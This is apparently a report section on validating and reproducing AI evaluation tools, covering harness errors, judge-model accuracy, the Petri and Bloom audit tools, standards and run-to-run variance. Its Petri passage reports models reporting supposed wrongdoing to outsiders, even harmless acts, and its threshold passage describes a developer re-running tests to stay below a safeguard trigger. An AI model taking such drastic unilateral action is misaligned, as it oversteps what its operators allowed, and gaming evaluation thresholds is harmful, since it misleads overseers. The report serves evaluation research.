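Liu could not have audited HAL without its public records. Liu read two leaderboards' files in a few days, and HAL's maintainers could confirm the result because Liu had published the scripts. Dong and colleagues also relied on public records of what agents had done, and Buchanan and colleagues used bug reports from users.

But the HAL errors were in public files, and HAL's own team, who were best placed to notice them, had missed them. The team had analysed HAL's logs closely enough to find test tasks among a third scaffold's examples, and had withdrawn that scaffold's results. They stopped maintaining HAL's code in July 2026, about two months before Liu reported the errors. Publishing the files made an audit possible, but nobody was responsible for doing one. Liu was a volunteer with no official role, and errors in a leaderboard that attracts no such volunteer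 could remain indefinitely.

The episode records were at least as useful as the code for finding errors. Tau-bench's code shows that the scorer waits for a formal ending, but only the records showed that Generalist failed to reach one about half the time. A confidential reviewer with the transcripts could find this kind of error, which an outsider could not find from the harness alone.

Not every discovery depends on outsiders. Chen, and Gilda and Gilda, found faults in harnesses they had built, and Anthropic found the incidents in its own transcripts. In Anthropic's case, though, the first search was incomplete and nobody else could have checked it. Anthropic has since given METR wide access to the transcripts and permission to interview staff, initially for eight weeks.

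The errors described here can't show whether open or closed tools are more accurate, because almost all of them come from public software or public records, which are what researchers can study. The 57 harnesses, for example, all had public issue pages. A company with a closed harness may fix its faults privately or never find them, and either way outsiders have no record to count. Nobody can therefore calculate an error rate for closed tools to compare with the rate for open ones. A closed harness may have no publicly known errors only because no outsider has been able to check it.

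## How AI evaluation software could be validated, and by whom

Liu, Chen and the other researchers found most of these errors after the software had produced scores. Validation means looking for such errors beforehand. For an AI audit, validators have to check whether the code computes what its makers say it does and whether the score measures what the auditors claim.

When drug companies validate R, they show only that the software calculates correctly. For example, a company can show that its program correctly averages patients' scores on the ADAS-Cog memory test. Doctors and regulators separately settle the medical question of whether the ADAS-Cog is a good measure of Alzheimer's disease. An AI auditor rarely has a settled measure to rely on, because the same team may choose the test, write the scorer and word the claim.

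Checking the code alone would not have revealed the refusals that Dubois and colleagues found in their hacking test, because the scorer was working correctly.

### Does the code compute what it should?

In the simplest check, a known-answer test, the tester replaces the AI model with a script that sends prepared replies. If the script answers seven of ten questions correctly, the harness must report 70%. The script should also send awkward replies, such as a correct answer in unusual notation, an empty message, or a finished task with no closing message. That last test would have exposed HAL's unscored episodes.

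Real agents behave in more varied ways than scripts, so the tester also needs real transcripts. Two or more people read a set of stored transcripts and agree on the right verdict for each. Whenever someone changes the harness, the tester replays the set through the scorer and investigates every verdict that differs from the agreed one. Liu and Chen used replays to find errors in old results, and a harness maker could use them before each release. Replays can't reveal faults in the live part of a test, such as a sandbox with an unintended internet connection, so someone has to test the sandbox directly.

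A harness can pass all its tests because the tests are weak. To find out, the tester breaks the scorer on purpose, for example by making it accept any answer that contains a digit, and checks whether the tests now fail. Programmers call this mutation testing. Chen planted faults this way, and the share that the tests caught is much better evidence than a statement that all tests passed. Each missed fault shows the maker which check to add.

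The fourth check is to count how many attempts the scorer graded, since a harness may record ungraded attempts as failures, as HAL did. Suppose a scorer grades 51 of 100 attempts and passes 30. The published score would be 30%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 79%, depending on how many of the 49 ungraded attempts succeeded. A harness should store "not graded" as a separate result and show the percentage of attempts graded next to the score.

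All of this evidence applies to one version of the scorer, so the auditor has to keep to that version and record it. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the fullest official advice on this. The network brings together bodies from nine countries and the European Union, including the British and American institutes. It recommends three-part version numbers in which the first part changes when the test's design changes significantly and the last when someone fixes a bug. It also asks evaluators to record the commit hash, a code that identifies the exact state of the software. A bug fix isn't necessarily minor, since the one in tau2-bench's banking tests changed the ranking.

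A judge model is also part of the scorer, and it is harder to keep fixed. Different companies may serve the same model with different limits on text length, or in a compressed form that performs worse. The International Network therefore wants evaluators to record the provider and keep the judge's logs. To detect problems with how the tested model is served, it suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to find faults, but an auditor who investigates only the results that disagree with the developer's will tend to end up with the developer's scores.

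When the scorer is a judge model, the code can pass all these checks and the verdicts can still be wrong. For example, the harness may send the judge the right transcript and store its answer correctly, but the judge may have classified a joke as a threat.

### Does the score measure what the audit claims?

In its guidance, the network asks evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they run any tests, and then to justify their choice of test. Much of this rests on argument, but data can reveal some faults.

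*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applies a check from educational testing to tests with fixed answers. The check assumes that models that do well on a test overall will also tend to do better on each question. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the question may be ambiguous or the answer key may be wrong. The researchers applied three statistics based on this idea to nine benchmarks and had experts read the flagged questions. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws.

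Such flaws can greatly change how models rank. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions in GSM8K, a popular mathematics test, as invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original test and second from the top on the corrected one.

The method needs answers from many models, and it assumes that the test measures a single ability. In a test that mixes chemistry with programming, a sound chemistry question could look faulty because the models that are best at programming fail it. The method also can't detect a flaw that makes every model fail. Truong and colleagues point out that grading faults take more work to find than faulty questions, because someone has to read the models' answers.

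Human judgement is the usual standard for free text. Experts label a random sample of transcripts without seeing the judge model's verdicts, and the auditor compares their labels with those verdicts. The auditor should then calculate sensitivity, the share of real violations that the judge model catches, and specificity, the share of clean transcripts that it clears.

An agreement rate can be misleading on its own. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* gives the example of test data in which 90% of cases are passes, so a judge that passes everything can look accurate. The problem is worse in safety audits, where violations are often rare. If 2% of transcripts contain a violation, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the experts 98% of the time. A judge that catches 90% of violations and clears 95% of clean transcripts agrees with them only 94.9% of the time, although it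 is far more useful.

Experts also disagree with each other, and the auditor should report how often. A claim that a judge is 98% accurate means little if the experts who supplied the labels agreed on only 85% of the transcripts.

### Petri, where one model questions and another grades

Petri, Anthropic's open-source audit tool, now under new management, depends on AI models at both stages. Anthropic has used it in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its accuracy matters beyond research. An audit has four steps:

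1. A researcher writes a seed, a short instruction in ordinary language. One example in Petri's documentation asks the tool to probe whether a model can work out when its training data ended.
2. An auditor model plans a scenario and starts a conversation with the target, the model under test. It can play the user, invent tools and make up what those tools return. If a line of questioning leads nowhere, it can roll the conversation back and try another.
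3. A judge model reads the transcript, scores it on several dimensions, such as deception, and cites the passages that concern it.
4. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Petri runs on Inspect, with the seeds as the dataset, the auditor as the solver (given 30 turns in the documentation's example) and the judge as the scorer. The code checks described above therefore apply to Petri as they do to any other harness.

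The validity of Petri's scores is harder to establish. Its first public test covered 14 models and 111 seeds. In some scenarios, the target worked inside a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing. Several models tried to report it to outsiders, some even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic considers such reporting generally inappropriate for current models because they often misunderstand what they see. Someone who disagrees would want a different rubric, and comparing the judge with expert labels could not settle that dispute. Some scoring dimensions are also loosely defined. One default dimension in Petri's documentation covers anything that "warrants attention for any reason", which two careful experts could easily apply differently.

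A low score from Petri can mean that the target behaves well, that the auditor never gave it a real opportunity to misbehave, or that the judge missed what it did. Anthropic encountered the second problem when it made the scenarios more realistic for Petri 2.0. Several models then took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, staff concluded that this was probably because some models had missed the temptations, which now came later and amid more routine material, and not because their behaviour had improved.

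### How accurate is Petri's judge?

There is little public evidence about how accurate Petri's judge is. Anthropic's announcements of Petri and Petri 2.0 give no figure for how often the judge agrees with people. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran 181 seeds with each of two auditor models, producing 362 transcripts per target model. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript. Using several judges reduces the influence of any one company's model, but it doesn't show that the judges are right, since all three could make the same mistake.

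Anthropic also says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The absolute values depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. A deception score of 0.02 therefore doesn't mean a model deceives people in 2% of its conversations.

Some later users of Petri's judge compared its ratings with human annotations on one dimension, whether a model mentions that it is being tested. They then changed the judge to score one dimension at a time.

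There is more evidence for Bloom, a related Anthropic tool. According to Anthropic, Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly, while Bloom generates many scenarios for one behaviour the researcher chooses. To check Bloom's judge, Anthropic labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the labels with scores from 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75.

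This rank correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't give an error rate. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would still have a perfect rank correlation, yet it would flag too many transcripts if the auditor used a fixed cut-off. Forty transcripts spread over several behaviours are also too few to show how well the judge scores any one behaviour.

The choice of cut-off also matters. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has built a tool in which several reviewer models read each transcript. According to NIST, the models give a reason for each detection, cite the relevant messages and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI averages the scores, and in one set of results it reported only detections that averaged at least 5. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more real cases.

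### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

An auditor who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the reported violation rate with simple algebra. Suppose the judge catches 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of clean transcripts (its specificity), and the model commits a violation in 2% of 10,000 transcripts. The judge would then flag about 180 real violations and 490 clean transcripts, for a reported rate of 6.7%. Subtracting the 5% false positive rate from 6.7%, then dividing by the difference between the 90% sensitivity and the 5% false positive rate, recovers the true rate of 2%.

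| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Clean transcripts | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 6.7% of the transcripts, more than three times the true rate. Nearly three quarters of the flags are false alarms, because clean transcripts are much more common than violations.

The flagged rate is the sum of the two cells in the first column, expressed as shares:

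flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%.

False alarms also hide differences between models. A second model with twice the violation rate, 4%, would have a flagged rate of 8.4%. A reader who saw 6.7% and 8.4% would probably think the two models were similar.

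The correction is only as accurate as the estimates that go into it. If the 95% specificity comes from 200 clean transcripts, of which the judge cleared 190, its margin of error is about 3 percentage points. At a specificity of 98%, the formula gives a true rate of about 5.3%. At 92%, it gives a negative number, which in practice means zero. So even if the other figures are exact, the data are consistent with a true violation rate anywhere from zero to about 5.3%.

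Labelling more clean transcripts narrows the margin slowly. Experts would have to label about 7,300 to bring it down to half a percentage point, and the corrected rate would then lie between about 1.4% and 2.6%.

It takes less work to have people read all 670 flagged transcripts. They would separate the 180 real violations from the false alarms, so the estimate would no longer depend on the judge's specificity. The auditor would divide 180 by the sensitivity of 0.90 to get 200 violations, or 2% of the 10,000 transcripts. If that sensitivity came from a test in which the judge flagged 45 of 50 known violations, the rate would lie between about 1.8% and 2.2%, leaving aside chance variation in the transcripts themselves.

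But 50 known violations are hard to collect. If 2% of transcripts contain a violation, experts would have to read about 2,500 random transcripts to find 50. The auditor could stage violations instead, though staged ones may be easier to catch. Both methods also assume that the judge is as accurate on the new model's transcripts as on those used to test the judge. If the new model's violations were better hidden, the judge's sensitivity would fall and the corrected rate would be too low, with no visible sign of the error.

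### Planting a behaviour and seeing whether the tool finds it

Comparing a judge with experts tests only the last stage of a Petri audit. To test the whole process, researchers can give a model a known bad habit and run the complete tool on it. If the auditor creates a suitable opportunity for 60% of such models, and the judge then catches 90% of the violations, the tool finds only 54% of the planted habits, compared with the 90% that researchers would measure by testing the judge alone.

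Anthropic tested Bloom in roughly this way in 2025. It used written instructions to give Claude models ten unusual habits, then checked whether Bloom could distinguish each altered model from the ordinary one. Bloom did so for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion. Researchers who read the transcripts found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so Bloom's scores for that habit may have been right and the planted habit may have been a poor test.

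Nine out of ten is a good result, but the sample is small, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The test was also easier than a real audit in two ways. Bloom's users tell it which behaviour to look for, whereas an auditor often doesn't know what is wrong with a model. Habits that come from written instructions are also probably more obvious than those learned in training. In a stricter test, one team would plant habits through training, and another would run the audit without knowing what they were or whether a given model had any. Unaltered models are as important to the test as altered ones, because they are needed to measure how often the tool raises a false alarm.

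### What the standards ask for

Governments and standards bodies ask evaluators for parts of this, mostly in voluntary documents.

NIST published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers setting objectives, choosing and running tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is for technical staff at developers, companies that use AI, and outside evaluators. The comment period closed on 31 March. In July, the international network's guidance, which builds on the guide, still cited the draft.

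Some commenters wanted more from the NIST draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on research into how reliable AI agents are. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a small standards group, observed that the draft's nine practices do not cover certification or how often evaluators should repeat a test. It argued that certification has requirements that internal testing does not, including fixed pass marks, a record of who has handled the evidence, and an independent evaluator.

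The network completed its own document at a meeting in Seoul, and the AI Security Institute announced it on 23 July in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document recommends that evaluators validate a judge model against human judgements on a representative sample, and consider using several judges and measuring how often they agree. It also recommends that they start with small runs to catch bugs, tune their prompts on different questions from the ones they report, and publish a margin of error. Separately, NIST reports in NIST AI 800-3 that a more elaborate statistical model can often measure the uncertainty of a score more precisely, based on results from 22 AI models.

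However, the network's guidance leaves out most of what a safety audit does, including tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and attempts to break a model's safeguards. It does say that many of its practices also suit agents, but it was not written for capture-the-flag tests or Petri audits. It also sets no minimums, such as how many transcripts experts should label or what sensitivity a judge should reach.

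More drafts are in progress. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for organisations that design their own tests. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do a task.

European rules have more legal force but little technical detail. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) quotes the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of certain general-purpose models to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but doesn't name any. The accompanying code of practice requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility.

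ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, covers laboratories that test anything from drinking water to electrical equipment, and has no provisions specific to AI. A laboratory must confirm that it can carry out a published method properly before using it, and must validate any method it has invented or changed. It must estimate the uncertainty of its measurements and keep records good enough for someone to repeat the work. It must also monitor its results, where possible by comparing them with other laboratories' results, and manage threats to its impartiality.

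The standard requires a laboratory to validate the systems that handle its data, but lets it treat ordinary commercial software as sufficiently validated for the uses it was designed for. That exception is reasonable for a spreadsheet, but it would not justify leaving a judge model untested, because the model's maker can't know which violations an auditor will use it to find. The standard does not require software to be open source.

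### Maker, user, laboratory or government

The maker of a harness is best placed to test its code because it knows the software and can run known-answer tests and replays automatically with each release. But makers tend to test for the faults they have thought of, and HAL's team missed errors in its public files.

The user has to judge whether a tool suits a particular audit, as a drug company must for its own trial. Anthropic and Meridian Labs, which now develops Petri with a team from the UK institute, cannot know in advance whether Petri's judge will recognise a violation of a particular bank's rules on customer data. In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, users can write their own seeds as well as choose from more than 170 supplied ones, and evidence about the supplied seeds may not apply to those that users write.

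Unlike either of them, an outside laboratory could credibly test a judge on labelled transcripts that its maker has never seen. Research on search engines already has something similar. In 2026, TREC, a long-running series of tests organised by NIST, set up a task in which teams submit judging software as code. The organisers supply anonymised results from other systems and compare the software's verdicts with manual labels. The labels cover the relevance of search results rather than safety violations, but the same format would work for both. The laboratory would need transcripts and reference solutions from the people who make the tests. NIST already encourages them to share both, if necessary only on request to keep the solutions out of training data.

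Governments could supply the shared material. In its AI Technology Evaluation programme, NIST provides unseen data, metrics and scoring (Defense One, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A government body could maintain a sealed set of expert-labelled safety transcripts in the same way. But it shouldn't be the only validator of a tool it built, which rules out the UK institute as the independent validator of Inspect.

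These roles complement each other fairly well. The maker tests the code, the user tests whether the tool suits the purpose, and a laboratory checks the judge on hidden material that one or more governments have paid for. The laboratory check hardly exists yet for safety audits.

### Cost, and tools that keep changing

Expert labels are the main expense, since automatic tests of the code cost little to run once written. If a specialist needs 15 minutes per transcript, labelling 200 takes 50 hours and reading the 670 flagged transcripts in the example takes about 170. Labelling 7,300 takes about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The International Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and calls it an open question which of its practices they should prioritize. Auditors could reasonably start by counting the graded attempts and running known-answer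 tests in every audit, since both cost little, and have experts check the judge only when a finding depends on it. Shared labels would help small auditors most, because otherwise each must pay for its own.

A more serious objection is that the tools change faster than anyone could certify them. Developers release new models, including the ones used as judges, every few months, and a certificate for last spring's version of Petri would be of little use in assessing today's. El Filali and Bedar think regulators have avoided technical detail partly because prescriptive rules would soon be out of date.

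The objection is sound against certifying a product once and for all, but it has less force against the checks themselves. A maker can rerun known-answer tests and replays after every change, and can test a new judge in an afternoon using an old set of labelled transcripts. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 also covers a laboratory's competence in particular kinds of testing rather than one version of a program, and some accreditation bodies let a laboratory update its methods without a new assessment each time.

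The objection remains strong for the judge's error rates, because they depend on the model under test as well as on the judge. Transcripts from 2025 may contain cruder violations than transcripts from a model released this month. An auditor can keep the old set to check that a new judge is no worse, but needs experts to label a fresh sample of the current model's transcripts before correcting that model's violation rate.

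## Whether another party can reproduce the result

A well-validated harness can still produce a score that nobody else can reproduce, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model. Reproducing a result should be easier for drug regulators, because a trial's data stay the same and a reviewer only has to run the sponsor's programs on them. But running those programs has proved harder than the R Consortium's test submissions suggested.

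### Three ways to repeat an evaluation

Another party can rescore the stored transcripts, rerun the same test on the same model, or repeat the study with new test items.

Re-scoring checks the auditor's scoring rules and arithmetic. It is the closest match to an FDA reviewer's work. *Review Experience with R based Submissions* (Cho, 2023), by one such reviewer, defines reproducibility as obtaining "consistent results using the same data". If the scorer is ordinary code, such as a search for a flag, the second result should match the first exactly.

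A judge model may give different verdicts when it grades the same transcript twice. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) measured this on Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge model grades open-ended answers. When the judge graded the same answers again with the same settings, the total score changed by only about a point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. That much variation could be acceptable in an audit that reports only an average, but not in one that reports a violation in a particular transcript.

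Re-scoring can also look more consistent than it is. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool for analysing Inspect transcripts that can reuse judge responses cached from an earlier scan, so two scans may agree only because they contain the same responses. Measuring the judge's consistency requires starting each repeat with an empty cache.

Re-running the test shows whether the first score was partly luck, while testing with new items shows whether the conclusion holds beyond one set of questions. A model that had memorised the 40 Cybench challenges would do well every time an auditor re-ran them, but might fail on 40 new ones.

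A result can pass these checks and still be wrong, since repeating tau2-bench's faulty rescoring command would presumably give the same wrong scores.

### What FDA staff reproduced in the pilots

The R Consortium sent pilot 1 to the FDA on 22 November 2021. It contained R scripts for tables and analyses, plus a package that stood in for a company's confidential code. According to the minutes of the next meeting (R Consortium, 2021), the FDA considered the submission "partially successful". Cho had produced the tables, but she couldn't find the package and had to download it from the working group's public website. She had overlooked the unpacking instructions in the reviewer's guide. Some programs also failed because her computer lacked packages that other packages needed. In a real application, the FDA would have sent the company at least one formal request for information.

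The FDA also found switched column labels and a p-value that rounded differently, possibly because the two sides used different operating systems (R Consortium, 2022). The team submitted a corrected version in February 2022. By March, FDA staff had installed the packages, re-run the scripts and reproduced the results (R Consortium, *Successful R-based Test Package Submitted to FDA*, 2022). They had also written their own R programs to check the analysis.

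Pilot 2 added an application built with Shiny, an R tool for making interactive web pages. The FDA's comments were minor, and it sent its final letter in September 2023, according to the R Consortium's *Shiny App Successfully Reviewed by FDA CDER Staff (Pilot 2 Announcement 2)* (2023). Cho pointed out that someone could use the application's filters to try many groups of patients and report only the favourable ones, a risk that a fixed table doesn't have.

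The R Consortium reported that FDA reviewers also replicated pilot 1's four analyses from the data sets the team had made in R for pilot 3. Leng and Laxamana (2024), in *News from R Submissions Working Group*, grouped most of the FDA's comments on the three pilots into three themes. Two of these, clear statistical methods and good statistical practice, apply to any programming language. The third was documentation of the computing environment, including package dependencies and expected warnings.

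Pilot 4 was meant to spare reviewers that setup work by sending the environment with the analysis. Reviewers tried it on about 15 computing environments, according to the R Consortium's *Minutes 2025-12-05* (2025). The FDA sent its letter in May 2026, and the R Consortium's *Beyond Feasibility* (2026) summarises the findings. The WebAssembly version, which runs in a web browser, had no major problems, but reviewers still had to restore the R packages to build the application and start a web server to view it.

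The container version used a program called Docker. On Windows, Docker Desktop requires a component called Windows Subsystem for Linux, which some FDA computers may not allow. The agency also restricts which versions of Docker its staff can install on their laptops. The FDA concluded that containers don't yet remove the need for manual setup and may not be robust enough for submissions. According to the slides for *Shiny for Submission*, a security update has banned the Linux component from reviewers' computers and effectively blocked Docker submissions.

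According to the R Consortium's *R Submissions Working Group*, reviewers preferred WebAssembly to containers because they already had a browser. The team had expected them to find containers easier than WebAssembly, which is newer.

### Why reviewers began asking for SAS code

All four pilots worked, at least as demonstrations, but ordinary submissions have gone less well. *Minutes 2026-06-05* (Nantz, 2026) reports that FDA reviewers were increasingly asking companies for SAS equivalents of their R analyses. Cho told the meeting that she could rebuild the R environment and run the code for only about 10% of the R submissions she had reviewed.

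That figure is one person's experience. It comes from minutes the group drafted with help from Zoom's AI summaries, and the minutes don't give the number of submissions. But Cho had reproduced pilot 1 herself, so unfamiliarity with R is unlikely to explain the figure. She had also reported trouble rebuilding companies' environments in 2023, when the FDA had received only a few submissions that mixed SAS and R.

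Nantz suggested three causes: trouble running the code, differences between the statistical methods in SAS and R, and reviewers' greater familiarity with SAS. The group spent most of its time on the trouble running the code. In August, the R Consortium's *Making R Submissions Reviewable for FDA* (2026) described the common problems and recommended practices, with a note that they are not official FDA guidance.

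| Problem | Recommended practice |
|---|---|
| The review team first learns about R when the submission arrives | Discuss the software early, as the FDA's 2015 statement encouraged |
| The reviewer can't install the same package versions | Document the versions and test the installation on a clean system |
| A confidential package is missing or won't install | Include it, and test and document it as rigorously as a package on CRAN |
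| File paths exist only on the company's Linux system | Test the code on a standard Windows computer |
| Scripts rely on hidden settings or manual steps | Provide a clear starting point and running order, with no dependence on company systems |
| Functions are nested inside other functions, and much of the code only formats tables | Keep scripts readable and leave out unnecessary code |

Some companies had cited the pilots to justify using R. The group objected that the pilots used a small public data set and few packages, so they don't represent a typical submission. The pilots show that the FDA can reproduce an R analysis when the company has prepared it carefully and can talk to the reviewers, but not how often this happens in practice.

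Even a small submission can fail on the wrong version of R. In March 2026, the R Consortium recorded that Cho could not install the packages under R 4.5.2 while testing pilot 5, which concerns data formats. According to *Minutes 2026-04-03* (Nantz, 2026), she succeeded under version 4.4.3, which the team had used. One participant suspected an outdated package rather than R itself. The FDA has no set policy on R versions, so a company can't assume that a reviewer has the right one.

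Even if the R result was correct, a request for SAS code means that the company has to do the analysis twice, which removes much of the benefit of switching to R.

Open code can help even a reviewer who can't run it, because the reviewer can still read which patients a script excludes. In pilot 1, Cho finished her work only because the missing package was also on a public website. Confidential packages caused several of the recent failures. Publishing them on CRAN, which tests packages on Windows, would probably have exposed some of the faults.

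A reviewer has to run a script to confirm that it produces the table in the report. SAS is closed source, but a reviewer who has it installed can run a short SAS program immediately. Whether a program runs on the reviewer's own computer matters more for reproducing a result than its licence does. An AI auditor who publishes a harness should therefore ask an outsider to install and run it on an ordinary computer, using only the written instructions.

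### Models that change or disappear

An AI auditor needs the model as well as the harness to reproduce a result, and the model usually runs on someone else's servers. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of the 50 most used models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the developer had retired the model by the time the paper came out or would retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after its retirement.

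OpenAI was due to retire the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. Outsiders would then probably be unable to reproduce results such as the model's 15.7% score on the private tasks of *SWE-Bench Pro*.

Hosting companies also withdraw models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. In June 2026, Sarkar finished testing how consistently eight such models could list the parts of a prompt (*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, 2026). The host withdrew four of them on 15 July, and by mid-August ten of the 15 models named in the study were gone. Another researcher could download the weights and run the models elsewhere, but might get different results because the host's software and settings also affect the answers.

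The judge model can also become unavailable, and then nobody can repeat even the scoring. *CARE-MH* (2026) could not fully reproduce the results of MentalChat16K, a mental health benchmark, because the developers of its judge models had withdrawn them.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that the withdrawal of models was the only obstacle to reproduction directly linked to language models, and that it affects only commercial models. The other obstacles were familiar from older research. Eight of the studies it examined did not name the model they used.

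A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reported that a GPT model's prediction errors shifted sharply within a day in November 2024 and traced the shift to a change in OpenAI's service. A user who recorded only the model's name could not have explained the different results.

When several companies host the same open-weight model, its score can depend on which host the tester uses. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes running several models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Some hosts cut answers short, and others rejected requests when they were busy. One didn't receive the setting for how much reasoning the model should do, so the low, medium and high settings performed the same. In this experiment Epoch AI counted errors that persisted after three retries as wrong answers,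 although it normally resolves such errors before publishing a score. An auditor who didn't resolve them would be measuring the host's reliability along with the model's knowledge.

### Variation between identical runs

Even if the model stays the same, repeating a test rarely gives exactly the same score, because models normally choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable word.

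In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

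The same test can give different results mainly because the load on a server varies, according to an explanation by the company Thinking Machines that Willison, a software developer, quoted on his blog. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group can slightly change how the arithmetic is rounded, which can be enough to change a word. In an agent test, one different word can lead to a different command, after which the two attempts diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues found that attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text.

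A reported success rate also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could ever carry out an attack needs a figure like the 52.9%, while a company that wants dependable work needs one like the 15.5%.

Newer models' results also vary, though not all to the same degree. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight agents three times each on a set of programming tasks. The standard deviation of an agent's score (its typical distance from the average) was between 0.6 and 3.9 points, and the ranking hardly changed. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 desktop computer tasks in five runs, and 48 of the tasks received the same score every time. An auditor therefore has to measure the variation for each model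 and test.

A few repeats may not be enough to compare two similar agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Results typically varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. When two combinations were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

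The computer running the sandbox also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model and six levels of computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the recommended amounts strictly enforced. Up to about three times those amounts, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes and barely changed the score. Above that, the model could succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, so the test became easier.

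Anthropic has noticed that scores seem to change with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but it hasn't measured the effect. A developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, which an outside evaluator can't easily do.

Repeating a test more times reduces the effect of chance, but each run costs money. Epoch AI therefore ran its comparison of hosts only four times, although testers usually run such benchmarks eight to 32 times. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) describes a replication that needed more than 3,000 paid requests for its first two questions. The researchers also had to finish their work with one of the models they used before Anthropic withdrew it.

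### How close counts as the same result

Suppose an auditor gives a model 200 tasks. The model always solves 100 of them, never solves 60, and solves each of the other 40 half the time. On average it solves 100 + 20 = 120 tasks, or 60%.

Only the 40 unreliable tasks can change the score. Each contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 10. The standard deviation is the square root of 10, about 3.2 tasks, or 1.6 percentage points. Both runs vary by chance, so the difference between their scores has a larger standard deviation, the square root of 20, which is about 4.5 tasks or 2.2 points. About 95% of the time, two runs will score within about 4.4 points of each other (1.96 standard deviations).

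Real tests can contain an even larger share of unreliable tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on a test with 32 pass-or-fail checks. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

If a second auditor runs the 200 tasks and gets 57%, the two results are consistent. If the second auditor gets 52%, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the two should compare their settings. "The same result" therefore means nothing without a stated tolerance, and the right tolerance depends on what the second auditor repeats:

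| What the second auditor does | What can change the score | Range for 95% of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scores the stored transcripts with the same code | Nothing | 0 points |
| Re-runs the same 200 tasks | Luck on the 40 unreliable tasks | 4.4 points |
| Runs 200 new tasks | Luck, and which tasks are in the set | 9.6 points |

The last row assumes that both auditors draw their tasks at random from the same large pool. If the new tasks are harder, the gap could be much larger.

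A wide tolerance can hide a real change. If the developer's host made the model 3 points worse, two single runs would still fall within 4.4 points of each other about three times in four. Averaging five runs on each side narrows the tolerance to about 2 points but takes five times as many runs. The auditors should agree on the tolerance before the second test, because afterwards either could choose one that gives the answer they want.

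Chance matters most when a score is close to a threshold. Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 62% or more on this test. The model's true average is 60%, but about 13% of single runs would reach 62%. If the developer can re-run the test and choose which result to report, it can easily stay below the threshold, even with a model whose true average is above it.

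### What to keep when the model is gone

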